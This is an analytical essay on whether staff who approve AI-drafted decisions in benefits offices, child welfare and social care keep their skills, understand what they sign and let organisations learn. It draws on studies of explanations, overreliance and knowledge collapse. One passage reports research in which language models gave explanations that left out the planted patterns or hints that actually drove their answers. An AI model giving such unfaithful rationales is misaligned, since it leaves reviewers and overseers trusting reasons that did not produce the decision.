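Board games provide the best evidence that people can gain skill from AI. After the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, professionals began to train with superhuman programs. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a Go program to rate moves in professional games from before and after this change. The quality of play rose after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had recorded before, so they weren't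 just memorising openings the programs played. Yao cites a similar result from chess, where training with computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players.

A Go player chooses every move in a tournament herself and can then use a Go program to find her mistakes. A reviewer sees the AI's answer before she has tried the problem, and usually nobody tells her afterwards whether her decision was right. A player's dependence on the program also becomes visible in tournaments, because she starts losing, whereas a reviewer who depends on the software can do well by every measure her agency keeps.

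According to Yao, call-centre workers who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it. Feedback may also explain this result. The customer's next message presumably showed workers whether a suggested reply had worked, so they could learn from the suggestions. A caseworker might learn from an appeal that a decision was wrong, but the appeal may come months later and go to someone else, and many claimants never appeal.

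Yao's own research suggests that the same tool can help some people learn and hinder others. It covers 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for competitive programming. Yao couldn't observe who used AI, so the study relies on likely signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among users with no record of entering either of two major contests that ban AI, those with stronger signs of AI use improved less, and the difference was about 6% of the average gain. Among people who started in the AI era and reached one of these contests, those whose behaviour shifted more towards these signs tended to have higher team scores.

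Yao thinks the contests' qualifying rounds select people who use AI to practise rather than to avoid practice. That is plausible, but the evidence is only a correlation, and talented people also solve problems at the first attempt. If Yao is right, the people whose habits led to good contest results knew they would have to perform without AI. Most caseworkers do not face that requirement once a system is in place.

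### What is known about caseworkers

Hardly anyone has measured how well caseworkers decide without a tool after years of using one. The closest work is Philip Gillingham's *Decision-making tools and the development of expertise in child protection practitioners* (2011), which reports his research in Queensland, Australia. Workers there had to fill in structured forms that scored a family's risk and led to a recommended decision. Gillingham concluded that the forms could stop newcomers from developing expertise.

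Gillingham observed and interviewed workers but didn't test their unaided judgment, so his worry is well informed, but he didn't measure a loss of skill. The forms were also much simpler than today's software. The modern problem could be worse, because a form requires the worker to answer questions about the family and a finished draft doesn't. It could also be milder, because newcomers can get answers to their own questions from a language model, which a form can't provide.

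Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, didn't measure caseworkers' skill either, but their findings give a reason to care about it. They worked with a large Canadian child-welfare agency to test whether language models could track a family's progress from caseworkers' notes. The models could flag some gaps in the work but missed the developments that take social-work training to recognise, which is where practitioners would have wanted help. One of the models was Llama 3.1, from 2024, and newer ones may do better. If they don't, the software will leave caseworkers with the hardest judgments and take away some of the easier work they used to learn from, much as Bainbridge described.

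The lack of evidence is partly a measurement problem. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that current data on AI use show much more readily how people use the skills they already have than how they acquire new ones. Agencies' own figures have the same weakness. Nevada's turnaround times and accuracy checks measure a referee and a tool working together, and they would look the same whether or not she could still write a ruling herself. The agency could find out by having her write rulings on a few old appeals without the drafts. It would learn much more if it had also tested her before the tool arrived, but it will never have that earlier result for staff who train on the drafts from their first day.

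## Do reviewers understand the decisions they approve, and do explanations help?

A reviewer could pass a test of her skills and still not understand a decision she has approved. "Understanding" an automated recommendation can mean several things.

The Nevada referee may be able to predict what the system will recommend. After a few hundred drafts, she might notice that it usually sides with the employer when the employer has sent a detailed statement. She may also know why the system made a particular recommendation, for example that it gave that statement a lot of weight. Or she may be able to justify the decision on the facts of the case, for example by telling the warehouse worker that the supervisor's text message didn't count as a dismissal because the worker had already announced that she was leaving.

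People can have any of these abilities without the others. A referee who has never used the software and knows nothing about it can still justify her rulings. An engineer might know exactly which sentences pushed the tool towards "quit" but not whether the worker quit.

Reviewers who rubber-stamp drafts can still predict the conclusions, and may even get better at it, because they see so many. But they lose the ability to justify those conclusions, since they could only have learned to do that from the exhibits. They may not notice the loss, because the drafts rarely surprise them.

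Software makers usually try to help reviewers by adding an explanation of the recommendation. They hope reviewers will notice when the system's reasons are bad.

### What people learned about avocados

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested whether people take in the reasons that come with advice. Participants saw two meals and chose the one with more of a given nutrient (fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrate). Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. Eight of these facts came up three times each, in different meals. For each of the eight, the first question tested what participants already knew, the second sometimes came with help, and the third tested what they had learned.

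The help came from a simulated "Meal Assistant". The researchers told participants it was right most of the time, but it was always right. Each participant also answered some questions without it. After some of these they learned only whether their answer was correct, and after others they also read an explanation.

The scores below measure improvement since the first question, as a share of the improvement that was possible:

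(later score − first score) / (1 − first score)

Someone who goes from 50% correct to 70% gets 0.4. (For people who got worse, the formula divides by the first score instead.)

| What the assistant gave | People | Improvement with its help | Improvement on the later test | Later test, facts never explained | Later test, facts explained after the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
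| The same, but only after a first answer | 268 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation without a recommendation | 221 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

People who saw a recommendation with an explanation chose better meals, but they learned no more than people who got no explanation. The same explanation taught people a good deal when they read it after answering, so the explanation itself wasn't the problem. When the assistant gave the explanation without a recommendation, people had to work out for themselves which meal it favoured, and they both chose well and learned. Gajos and Mamykina repeated this last experiment with new participants and got the same results.

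The researchers had expected people to learn when they answered first and saw the advice afterwards, but people didn't. The researchers suggest that people may have accepted or rejected the recommendation without combining it with what they knew. Earlier research had found that answering first reduces overreliance. Forming her own view first may therefore help a reviewer resist bad advice, even if she still learns nothing from good advice.

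Someone who picks the avocado dish but can't use the fact about avocados a few minutes later probably couldn't have justified the choice. This is an inference, because the experiments tested learning and participants weren't asked to explain their choices. Participants had no special knowledge of nutrition and nothing at stake, so a professional might read explanations more carefully. Because the assistant was always right, the experiments also don't show how well people would do with a wrong explanation and no recommendation. People who enjoy effortful thinking learned more from explanations alone than people who don't (0.39 against 0.26).

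### The Harvard experiment

The Meal Assistant gave one-line explanations, whereas a language model can produce a long rationale for its recommendation. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) asked 228 people to screen 48 real entries to a competition for ideas on global health equity. Seventy-two of the screeners were experts connected with the organiser, MIT Solve, and the rest were community volunteers. They decided whether each entry should pass with no AI, with a recommendation from GPT-4, or with a recommendation and a written rationale. Each screener was randomly assigned two of these three conditions.

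The conference version of *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports that screeners who had AI were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with its recommendations than screeners who didn't. Most of this increase seems to come from the recommendation itself rather than from explanations. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of a newer version by the technology firm Okoone, puts agreement at 54% among people who never saw the recommendations and roughly 75% in both groups with AI. A widely used summary, given in Pan's blog post *The HITL Rubber Stamp Problem*, misleadingly reports the 19 points as the increase among people who received recommendations with explanations. It also says that narrative rationales added another 5 points, but that figure appears in neither of the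 2025 abstracts and is hard to reconcile with two groups that both agreed about 75% of the time.

The rationales did matter for some decisions. The first version separates objective criteria, which screeners could check against facts, from subjective criteria, which depended on their judgment. Rationales made no significant difference when the AI failed an entry on objective grounds. When it failed an entry on subjective grounds, screeners who saw a rationale followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often than those who saw only the recommendation. Experts and volunteers responded similarly.

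So the rationale persuaded screeners most when they had the least to check it against. In a Nevada appeal, a referee can easily check whether the worker filed on time. But she has to use judgment to decide whether an angry text message amounts to a dismissal, and she could easily accept a confidently written rationale instead.

The versions disagree about whether people given rationales made better decisions than people without AI. The conference abstract reports that both groups with AI made better decisions than people working alone, and that rationales added no improvement. But according to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the newer version finds that only recommendations without rationales improved decisions. Rationales made people more likely to follow advice to reject entries, including ones that an expert panel would have kept. In both versions, rationales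 increased agreement without improving decisions. If caseworkers react similarly, rationales would do the most harm in drafts that refuse someone a benefit.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people classify reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People did better with the AI than alone. Adding explanations didn't improve their results further, but it made them more likely to accept the AI's answers, right or wrong.

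It was important that the AI was no better than the people, because if an AI is right 90% of the time and its users 70%, anything that makes them agree with it more will raise their accuracy, even a nonsensical explanation. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (*Knowing About Knowing*, 2023) note that earlier studies had found explanations to improve performance only when the AI was better than both the people alone and the human-AI team.

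*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked people's eyes while they used an AI to plan nurses' shifts. Participants liked the explanations, but these didn't significantly change how much advice they accepted or how confident they felt. Participants did spend more of their attention on the explanation and less on the shift plan they were supposed to check. A manager watching them might well have thought they were reviewing the plan more carefully.

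### Explanations of biased advice

Kuhl and Bush (2025), in *When Bias Backfires*, tested *counterfactual* explanations, which describe a change that would have led to a different result. Their 294 participants played hiring managers and chose between two candidates 60 times, first 20 alone, then 20 with a simulated AI, then 20 alone again. When the candidates were a man and a woman, the AI always recommended the man to some participants and always recommended the woman to the others. It also told about half of all participants that it would have chosen the other candidate if, for example, that person's education score had been higher.

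This explanation was false, because the AI chose by gender and no education score would have changed its recommendation. Kuhl and Bush had matched the candidates so that the favoured one was always better at something, and the program mentioned one of those advantages. A participant who checked the explanation would have found that the rejected candidate did have a lower score.

When candidates had comparable qualifications, participants followed the AI about 70% of the time, and the explanations did not significantly change that rate. Only eight participants noticed any systematic bias. Another 51 offered theories about how the AI chose, for example that it based its choice on education or picked whichever candidate was on the left.

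In the final 20 decisions, participants who had seen no explanations moved towards the AI's preferred gender, while those who had seen them moved the other way. Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations made people resist the AI's preference, perhaps without realising it. The result comes from only 130 participants in four groups, so it needs repeating. Even if it holds up, favouring women because the software favoured men doesn't mean a manager understands the candidates any better.

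Accurate explanations that expose bias can also have mixed results. In an experiment described in Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?*, people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when its explanation highlighted gender than when it highlighted relevant information, but those overrides were no more accurate than the others. In Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), people acting as lenders overrode the AI more often when they learned that it penalised female or non-White borrowers. But when their bonus depended on repayment, they asked for its predictions and avoided the explanations, apparently because they preferred not to know about the bias.

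### Radiologists and opaque tools

Some professionals question a system that does not explain its recommendations. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), by Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina, studied radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital who used AI tools to help diagnose breast cancer and lung cancer and determine bone age. In all three, the tools often disagreed with the radiologists' first judgment without giving reasons, which left the radiologists less certain.

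Radiologists in only one of the three departments regularly tried to reconcile the AI tool's result with their own, which Lebovitz and colleagues call "AI interrogation". These radiologists used the tool's results in their final judgments. Radiologists in the other two departments didn't interrogate the tool or use its results in their decisions.

None of the departments fits the usual picture of rubber-stamping, probably because the radiologists had formed their own judgment before they considered the tool's. Those who questioned the tool's results couldn't find out how it had reached them, but they could justify a diagnosis by comparing the results with what they knew and deciding which was right. The study observed how people worked, so it doesn't show whether their diagnoses improved. This kind of checking also takes time that staff in a busy benefits office may not have.

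### Where a language model's reasons come from

A language model can provide the reasons that the radiologists' tools left out, but those reasons may have little to do with its recommendation. The model produces text a small piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text before it. If a draft begins by upholding the denial, the model will then write reasons that fit that conclusion. If the reasons come first, they can influence the conclusion, but so can anything else in the model's input, including details left out of the reasons. Lane and colleagues point out that the same process of generating probable text produces both the recommendation and the rationale. They regard the rationale as a plausible story that fits the recommendation, rather than a view of the model's inner workings.

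A model's explanation can omit what influenced its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models a series of multiple-choice questions whose right answer was always A. The models then often chose A for a new question even when it was wrong, and wrote explanations that defended A on its merits without mentioning the pattern. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, found that newer models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, also often used a planted hint without mentioning it.

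People also invent reasons for their decisions, as the computer scientist Ernest Davis pointed out in Communications of the ACM. A reason can be good even if it played no part in producing the software's recommendation. If the referee checks the draft's reasoning against the exhibits and finds it sound, she can adopt it, just as she could adopt a clerk's.

If the referee signs the draft ruling without checking it, the ruling gives a reason that may not have influenced the software and certainly didn't influence her. Suppose the draft treats the warehouse worker's missed shifts as proof that she quit, and the worker then proves that her supervisor had told her to stay away. Nobody can say whether the decision should now change, because the tool might have upheld the denial for some other reason and the referee never weighed the evidence. Asking the tool for its reason will only produce another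 plausible explanation. Somebody has to decide the case for the first time, even though the worker already has a signed ruling that claims to explain why she lost.

Checking the reasons also can't reveal every problem. If the tool tends to favor employers who write well, it could still give a respectable reason for each ruling, as Kuhl and Bush's simulated AI did for each candidate. A careful referee might confirm that every reason is true and still miss the pattern, which would show up only in a comparison of many rulings.

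### When explanations help

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to follow. People were also less likely to accept wrong answers when more money depended on being right. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people decide strategically whether an explanation is worth the effort.

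Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an earlier reading test in which participants could check an AI's summary by reading the passage or studying the AI's explanation. Studying the explanation was as hard as reading the passage, and participants mostly accepted the summary.

This fits the effort calculation, in which the reviewer stopped inspecting because an inspection took 2 units of effort and prevented only 1.8 units of harm. If an explanation takes her straight to the relevant page and halves the effort, inspecting becomes worthwhile. But a fluent explanation might also convince her that the system is wrong in only 1% of cases instead of 2%. She would then expect an inspection to prevent 0.9 units of harm, which is less than the 1 unit of effort it now takes, and she would stop inspecting again.

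An explanation also has to look different when the recommendation is wrong. A wrong route through a maze runs into a wall, so anyone who follows it will notice the error. The Harvard screeners' rationales had no such visible signs of error, at least on subjective criteria. A draft ruling can have some. If it says that the worker resigned on 3 May and cites the page of the exhibit, the referee can check this in seconds, but she would have to go through all the evidence to check a bare claim that it favours the employer on balance.

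The kind of explanation also matters. Kuhl and Bush cite a clinical study by Lee and Chew in which counterfactual explanations reduced overreliance by 21% compared with scores showing how important each feature was. This result doesn't show how either kind compares with no explanation. In a study by He and colleagues, 249 people answered logic questions with explanations meant to reveal the AI's internal states. These explanations didn't help them judge when to rely on the AI.

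A tutorial that showed people their own mistakes had a larger effect. Participants who had overestimated themselves had relied on the AI too little, and the tutorial made them better at judging when to follow it. But those who had underestimated themselves became worse at it, possibly because they now thought they were better than the AI. An agency that gives all its reviewers the same tutorial could therefore improve some reviewers' judgment while making others' worse.

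## What does an organisation stop learning when its staff only approve?

A caseworker who works through a file learns about one claimant and may also learn something about the rule she is applying. If she notices what she has learned about the rule and passes it on, her colleagues, trainers and the people who write the rules can all use it.

### What one appeal can teach an office

Suppose Nevada's guidance told referees to treat missed shifts as a sign that a worker had quit. That works for people who stop turning up, but badly for the warehouse worker, who missed her shifts because her supervisor had texted her not to come back. A referee who writes the ruling herself has to explain why the missed shifts don't count against this claimant, and in doing so discovers the gap in the guidance.

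A month later, a colleague refuses benefits to a cook in almost the same position. The two referees compare their rulings over lunch and disagree. Their supervisor looks for similar appeals, finds thirty, and writes a note on dismissals by text message. New referees study both rulings in training, and the agency starts asking employers for any messages they sent about shifts.

If both referees sign drafts, this probably never starts. The software has already fitted the facts to the guidance, so neither referee has to deal with the poor fit. The same tool drafted both rulings and reached the same result, so the referees have nothing to disagree about. The rulings still contain reasons, but this may make matters worse, because a supervisor who reads them will assume that two referees considered the missed shifts and found them convincing, and all thirty appeals will look like routine refusals.

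The agency might still hear about the gap from a court, a journalist or a determined claimant, but much later. An essay in Social Europe argues that institutions fail to notice this kind of loss because nearly everything they measure is output, and AI keeps output steady. It adds that much of what experienced officials know, such as which precedent governs an unusual case, exists only in their heads.

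### Approvals as evidence of accuracy

An agency that counts every approval as proof that the tool was right can greatly overestimate the tool's accuracy. Suppose a system is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and reviewers overturn 20 of those 100 recommendations and no others. The reviewers agree with the system in 98% of cases, although its accuracy is 90%. Their review raises the share of right decisions to 92%, but a manager who mistakes the agreement rate for the system's accuracy will think it is wrong in one case in 50 rather than one in 10.

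The gap between agreement and accuracy widens as the system gets worse. If reviewers always catch one error in five, they still agree with the system 90% of the time when it is wrong in half of all cases. If Nevada counted its referees' signatures as proof that the tool meets its contract's 90% standard, a tool that was right half the time could pass.

The log does further damage if the agency uses it to train the next version of the system, as Nevada hopes to do with its referees' decisions. A model retrained on this log learns the 80 remaining errors as correct answers. If the agency also tests the new model against the log, a model that reproduces every one of those errors will get a perfect score. What happens in the next 1,000 cases depends on what the errors were like:

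| After retraining | Errors by the new model | Overturned | Agreement in the log | Right decisions after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers still catch one error in five | 80 | 16 | 98.4% | 93.6% |
| Reviewers can't see the remaining errors | 80 | 0 | 100% | 92% |
| All the errors are of one type, and the model follows the majority | 100 | 20 | 98% | 92% |

Retraining a system on reviewers' corrections slowly improves it if they keep catching a fifth of its errors. But if they catch 20 out of 100 errors, those 20 were probably the easiest to see. If they can't see the other 80, they will approve everything once retraining has fixed the first 20, and the log will show no errors.

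In the last row, all 100 errors concern dismissals by text message, so the log contains 80 refusals and 20 grants for nearly identical appeals. A model that learns the most common answer will refuse all 100 and treat the 20 corrections as noise, although they were the only careful decisions in the group.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

The agency could ignore the log and compare its decisions with what happened afterwards, but it can't observe what would have happened if it had decided differently. This is known as the problem of *selective labels*. If the agency pays someone who wasn't entitled, it may later discover the mistake from wage records. If it refuses someone who was entitled, it will probably find out only if she appeals. The mistakes it knows about will therefore include many wrong grants and few wrong refusals, and a model trained on them will learn to refuse more people.

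Even without software, an organisation learns little about the cases it doesn't investigate. But when staff decide for themselves, they disagree about which cases to investigate, so some check cases that others would have dismissed. Suppose a child-abuse hotline receives 1,000 calls a year that its tool scores as low risk. Screeners who use their own judgment investigate 200 of them and find 30 children in danger. If the screeners instead approve every low score, they will investigate none of these calls and find no children in danger. The county can then no longer tell whether the tool is right about all 1,000 calls or misses at least 30 children a year.

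Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study of bail judges relied on cases where judges disagreed with the algorithm, so it would have been impossible if every judge had followed its recommendations.

### Many reviewers with one opinion

AI advice can make each member of a group more accurate while making the group as a whole less accurate. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, using a mathematical model, experiments and a simulation. AI advice made people's answers more accurate but also more alike. People lost some of their "unique human knowledge", meaning what they know that the AI doesn't. In the simulation, which used data from the experiments, groups of people with AI were far less effective than groups without it.

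Suppose five referees each answer a hard question correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority of them will be right about 84% of the time. Now suppose all five always follow a tool that is right 75% of the time. Each referee's accuracy rises from 70% to 75%, but the majority's falls from 84% to 75%, because all five now give the same answer and no one corrects the tool's mistakes.

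These experiments predate today's language models, but the mechanism depends only on whether people still have knowledge that the AI lacks, not on how good the AI is. Newer research supports the value of separate judgments. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 2,100 short case descriptions and five leading AI models, in which mixed groups of doctors and models gave the most accurate diagnoses. The researchers simulated these groups by combining over 40,000 existing diagnoses, so the doctors' answers could correct the models' and vice versa. A doctor who only approves a model's diagnosis gives such a group no separate diagnosis to combine.

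Benefits offices rely on second opinions in appeals, such as a supervisor's spot-check of a ruling. The check is worth much less if the supervisor starts from the same AI draft as the official who made the ruling.

Fügener and colleagues suggest personalising the advice, and report that this worked well for both individuals and groups. It would be awkward in a public office, where a tool is supposed to treat people consistently. Two claimants with identical facts could, by design, receive different recommendations because they had different referees.

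### A model of knowledge collapse

The effects could build up over generations. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model people who need both general knowledge shared by a community and knowledge of their own case. A doctor, for example, needs to know how a disease works and what is wrong with a particular patient. They assume that knowledge of the case is worthless without general knowledge.

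In the model, a person's effort produces both knowledge about their own case and general knowledge. People make the effort only for the sake of their own case, because each person's contribution to general knowledge is too small to benefit them. When AI advises them on their case, they sensibly make less effort, and each of them is at least as well off as before, given what the community already knows. But they add less to general knowledge for the people who come after them.

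General knowledge also goes out of date. Let X be its precision, which is one divided by the variance of the community's best estimate. The next generation inherits X′, where

1/X′ = 1/(X + kE) + Σ²

The community's total effort, E, adds kE to its stock of general knowledge, X, where k is how much each unit of effort adds. When X is small, changes in the world destroy about Σ²X² of that knowledge, where Σ² is how much the world changes between generations. The effort needed to keep X steady is therefore proportional to X².

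People also put in less effort as X falls, because learning about a case is less useful to someone who doesn't understand the subject. When X is small, their effort is proportional to X^(ε/2), where ε, the elasticity of effort, is the percentage by which effort changes when its payoff changes by 1%.

Suppose knowledge, X, halves, so the effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter. If the elasticity, ε, is 2, people cut their effort by half, which is still more than enough, and knowledge recovers. If ε is 6, they cut their effort to an eighth, so knowledge shrinks again and they cut their effort further. The dividing line is an elasticity of 4.

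Below that line, better AI advice reduces general knowledge but can't leave a community permanently without any. Above it, a community that starts with too little knowledge eventually loses all of it, and better AI advice raises the starting amount needed to avoid this. Once the AI passes a critical level of precision, general knowledge collapses however much the community had at first.

Long-run welfare can rise at first as AI improves, but it eventually falls. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore suggest that a regulator could deliberately make the AI's advice less precise, withholding it entirely until knowledge had recovered and then capping its precision at the level best for long-run welfare. They emphasise that this level stays clear of the tipping point, but their formula suggests a fairly thin margin. When a community is extremely good at sharing knowledge and its elasticity is above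 4, the best precision is more than 80% of the precision that causes collapse. A regulator who couldn't measure either level would have trouble keeping the AI's precision between them.

The paper is purely theoretical and has not been peer reviewed, but it cites evidence that people contribute less to shared knowledge when they can ask a chatbot. Activity has fallen on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, and people read and write less on Wikipedia about subjects that ChatGPT covers well. These declines support one step of the argument, but they are far from a society losing all its knowledge.

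Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that each generation in the model consists of identical people who make a single choice about effort, and that the generations don't overlap. In public offices, generations do overlap, and someone who has processed claims for 17 years can teach newcomers what the software doesn't. This should slow the decline, but it won't stop the decline if the newcomers only approve drafts, because they will later be the veterans.

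The baseline model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI add some, general knowledge falls to a low level rather than to zero. They consider this change to the model most realistic for games and formal proofs, where a computer can check the answer. It is less realistic for employment disputes, because no computer can check whether an angry text message amounted to a dismissal.

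Nobody has measured the elasticity of effort in a benefits office. Acemoglu and colleagues expect it to be lower where institutions enforce a minimum level of learning, as medical schools do, so an agency that requires thorough training might be safe. But the reviewer in the effort calculation went from inspecting every case to none when the error rate fell from 5% to 2%. If real reviewers behave similarly, their effort is very elastic near the point where checking stops being worthwhile.

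*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies AI that pools what people know and feeds it back to them, much as an agency does when it retrains a tool on its staff's decisions. It finds that if such a system updates too quickly, no robust choice of training weights will reliably improve learning. Specialised local systems help in every environment the paper considers, and replacing them with a single global one makes learning worse on at least one subject. This is a reason not to use one tool for every benefits office in a country, though it again comes from theory.

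### Information that officials can't verify

Public-administration researchers worry more about whether an agency can justify relying on what it knows. Fusi and Busuioc (2026), in *AI and Knowledge Disruption*, call this "epistemic integrity". They argue that AI sidelines the processes through which public organisations keep and use expertise, even as it gives them access to more information than ever. This is especially serious in welfare, policing and health, where agencies claim the right to decide partly on the grounds that they have experts, and that claim is weaker if the experts only approve AI recommendations.

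*Administrative Decision-Making with Generative AI* (2026) introduces a related idea, *epistemic boundedness*, which means being unable to verify whether the available information is true and what it is based on. Traditional theories of administration assume that officials have too little information or too little time to process it. A referee with a finished draft has plenty of information in a convenient form, but she may lack a way to tell whether the draft is sound.

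The essay recommends fixed procedures for verifying AI-generated content and *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which the software looks up documents and bases its answer on them. Retrieval should help when the documents are statutes or exhibits, but it may mislead when they are the agency's own past rulings. If referees have been signing drafts for years, the tool could support a new refusal by citing fifty earlier ones that it also wrote. The referee would see a settled line of decisions on a question that no person had considered.

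In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) argues that rubber-stamping matters even if the drafts are correct. He distinguishes believing something because a reliable source provided it from understanding the grounds for it, and counts only understanding as producing knowledge. Organisations need both, since nobody can work out everything personally. But if officials rely on accurate software for their conclusions, they have less reason to learn the grounds, and there may eventually be nobody in the agency who knows them. This is a philosophical argument, not a finding, but it has practical implications. When a legislature changes the law on quitting, an agency that has only a list of correct past answers can't work out which of them still hold.

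### Case notes written by software

AI can also change what an organisation knows by changing its records. Many British social workers now use AI transcription tools, which record a conversation and turn it into a case note or official document. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) reports that 85 local authorities used one such tool in 2025. The Ada Lovelace Institute, where Parker works, studied these tools across 17 local authorities. Its researchers conducted 39 interviews, mostly with social workers, according to *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, the transcript of a webinar held by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care.

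The social workers were overwhelmingly enthusiastic. Some had halved the time they spent on documents, while others saved two or three minutes at a time. Many felt more present in meetings because they no longer had to take notes. One used the extra time to message children about ordinary things, such as their day at school. Her authority may therefore know more about those children than it did when she wrote everything herself.

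But the tools also made serious mistakes. Social workers told the researchers they had caught gibberish in place of names and false reports of suicidal thoughts. Nobody knows how many mistakes they missed. Some spent a few minutes checking a document and others hours, and Parker notes that it is unclear how much checking is enough. She adds that a slight but persistent gender bias in summaries might be harder to spot than a plain falsehood. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports the institute's view that current approaches to ethics and evaluation are "limited and light-touch".

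A social worker who checks a note was at the meeting, but later readers, such as a colleague who takes over the case, a judge or an adult who asks to see her childhood records, have only the note. A fluent but wrong note may mislead them more than a missing one, because they can at least see a gap and ask about it. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the institute's warning that these tools create new ways for official records to misrepresent people's experiences.

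Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in the Scottish council of Dumfries and Galloway, told the CELCIS webinar that notes are now more detailed and accurate, and that staff in a pilot saved up to nine hours a week on average. He compares the tool to a Dictaphone with a typist built in. Staff must edit every note and take responsibility for it. Managers check that records are personal to each family and don't look AI-generated, which would catch generic phrasing but not a convincing mistake.

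The Dictaphone comparison fits a word-for-word transcript better than a summary. A social worker who summarises a difficult visit has to decide what mattered, and may realise only then that a father never answered a question. If the software writes the summary, she can read it, find nothing false and never notice the missing answer. The interviews don't establish how often this happens. Parker also acknowledges that AI-written notes could be as good as those of an overstretched social worker, or better, but nobody has yet independently compared them.

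### The case for searching old records

Agencies hold more information than their staff have time to read. Supporters of AI argue that it can make these records usable, and Fusi and Busuioc acknowledge that it seems to offer a solution to one of the oldest problems in administration, the limits on how much people can process. Filgueiras (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, expects AI to change how governments build knowledge, through a "hybrid intelligence" that arises when people and machines interact.

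Some evidence for this comes from child welfare. The Canadian agency that worked with Moon and colleagues suspected that its caseworkers stayed involved with some families for too long. Its files contained the goals agreed with each family and long notes on what had happened since, but caseworkers generally struggle to find the relevant parts of such notes. The language model could help match the notes to the goals and show where a case had stalled. Moon and colleagues also cite earlier projects that analysed the text of case notes to find work that observers in the office had overlooked and to study how procedures affect decisions.

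The same project also shows why an agency needs people who can do the work. The researchers labelled notes themselves to check the model and worked with practitioners from the agency, which is how they learned which developments it missed. An agency whose staff had only ever approved the model's output would have had much more trouble finding these omissions.

Software can also reveal inconsistent rulings. Nevada could use a language model to search ten years of rulings for how referees treated workers who had lost their jobs by text message. If half of the workers won and half lost on similar facts, the agency would learn that its guidance was unclear, and it could read the referees' reasons on both sides before deciding what to change. This would be faster and more thorough than waiting for referees to compare rulings informally, but it depends on referees having written their own rulings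 and disagreed. If Nevada repeats the search after ten years of referees signing AI drafts, it may find that every worker lost, with the same paragraph of reasons each time.

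## How does opacity make rubber-stamping worse in public administration?

A supervisor who searched Nevada's rulings could notice that every worker had lost for the same reason. Workers see only their own rulings, and a judge sees only the appeals that reach her court, so they are less likely to notice the pattern. They are even less likely to learn why the software recommended what it did. A system is *opaque* when the people concerned cannot find out how it reached its output. Rubber-stamping can happen without opacity, since people also sign clear memos without reading them. But opacity makes honest review harder and rubber-stamping harder to detect.

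### Secrecy, technical knowledge and complexity

Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016). The first is secrecy. A company may hide its method from competitors, and a government may hide its own from people who would exploit it. The second is a lack of technical knowledge, because most people can't read code or a statistical model even when they have access to it. The third is the complexity of the model. A machine-learning model can combine thousands of features in ways that don't match any reason a person would give. One of Burrell's examples was a spam filter that adds up weights for a huge number of words. An engineer can look up every weight, but few of them make sense as a reason for calling an email spam.

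Suppose a tax office's model gives an application for childcare benefit a fraud score of 0.9 out of 1. Each source of opacity causes different trouble for the caseworker who reviews the application, the applicant, the judge who hears her appeal and the auditor who inspects the office:

| | Secrecy | Lack of technical knowledge | Complexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caseworker | Her employer doesn't show her what raised the score | She may take 0.9 for a 90% chance of fraud, which it may not be | Nobody can give her a short and accurate list of causes |
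| Applicant | She may not know that a score exists | She doesn't know what to ask for | Full disclosure still doesn't tell her which fact to dispute |
| Judge | The case file doesn't contain the model | He needs an expert or has to take the agency's word | The expert can describe the method but perhaps not this result |
| Auditor | She needs legal powers or the supplier's consent | She may check the paperwork instead of the model | She has to test many cases, because reading the model won't expose its faults |

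Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, reports that Britain's police inspectorate found some officers treating the probability scores from facial recognition software as entirely accurate and making no follow-up inquiries. The inspectors also found that police forces weren't recording how they used the software, which leaves auditors very little to examine.

Judges had trouble with technical evidence long before AI. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) quotes US Supreme Court Justice John Paul Stevens, who admitted during deliberations over an emissions dispute that "when I get so confused, I go with the agency."

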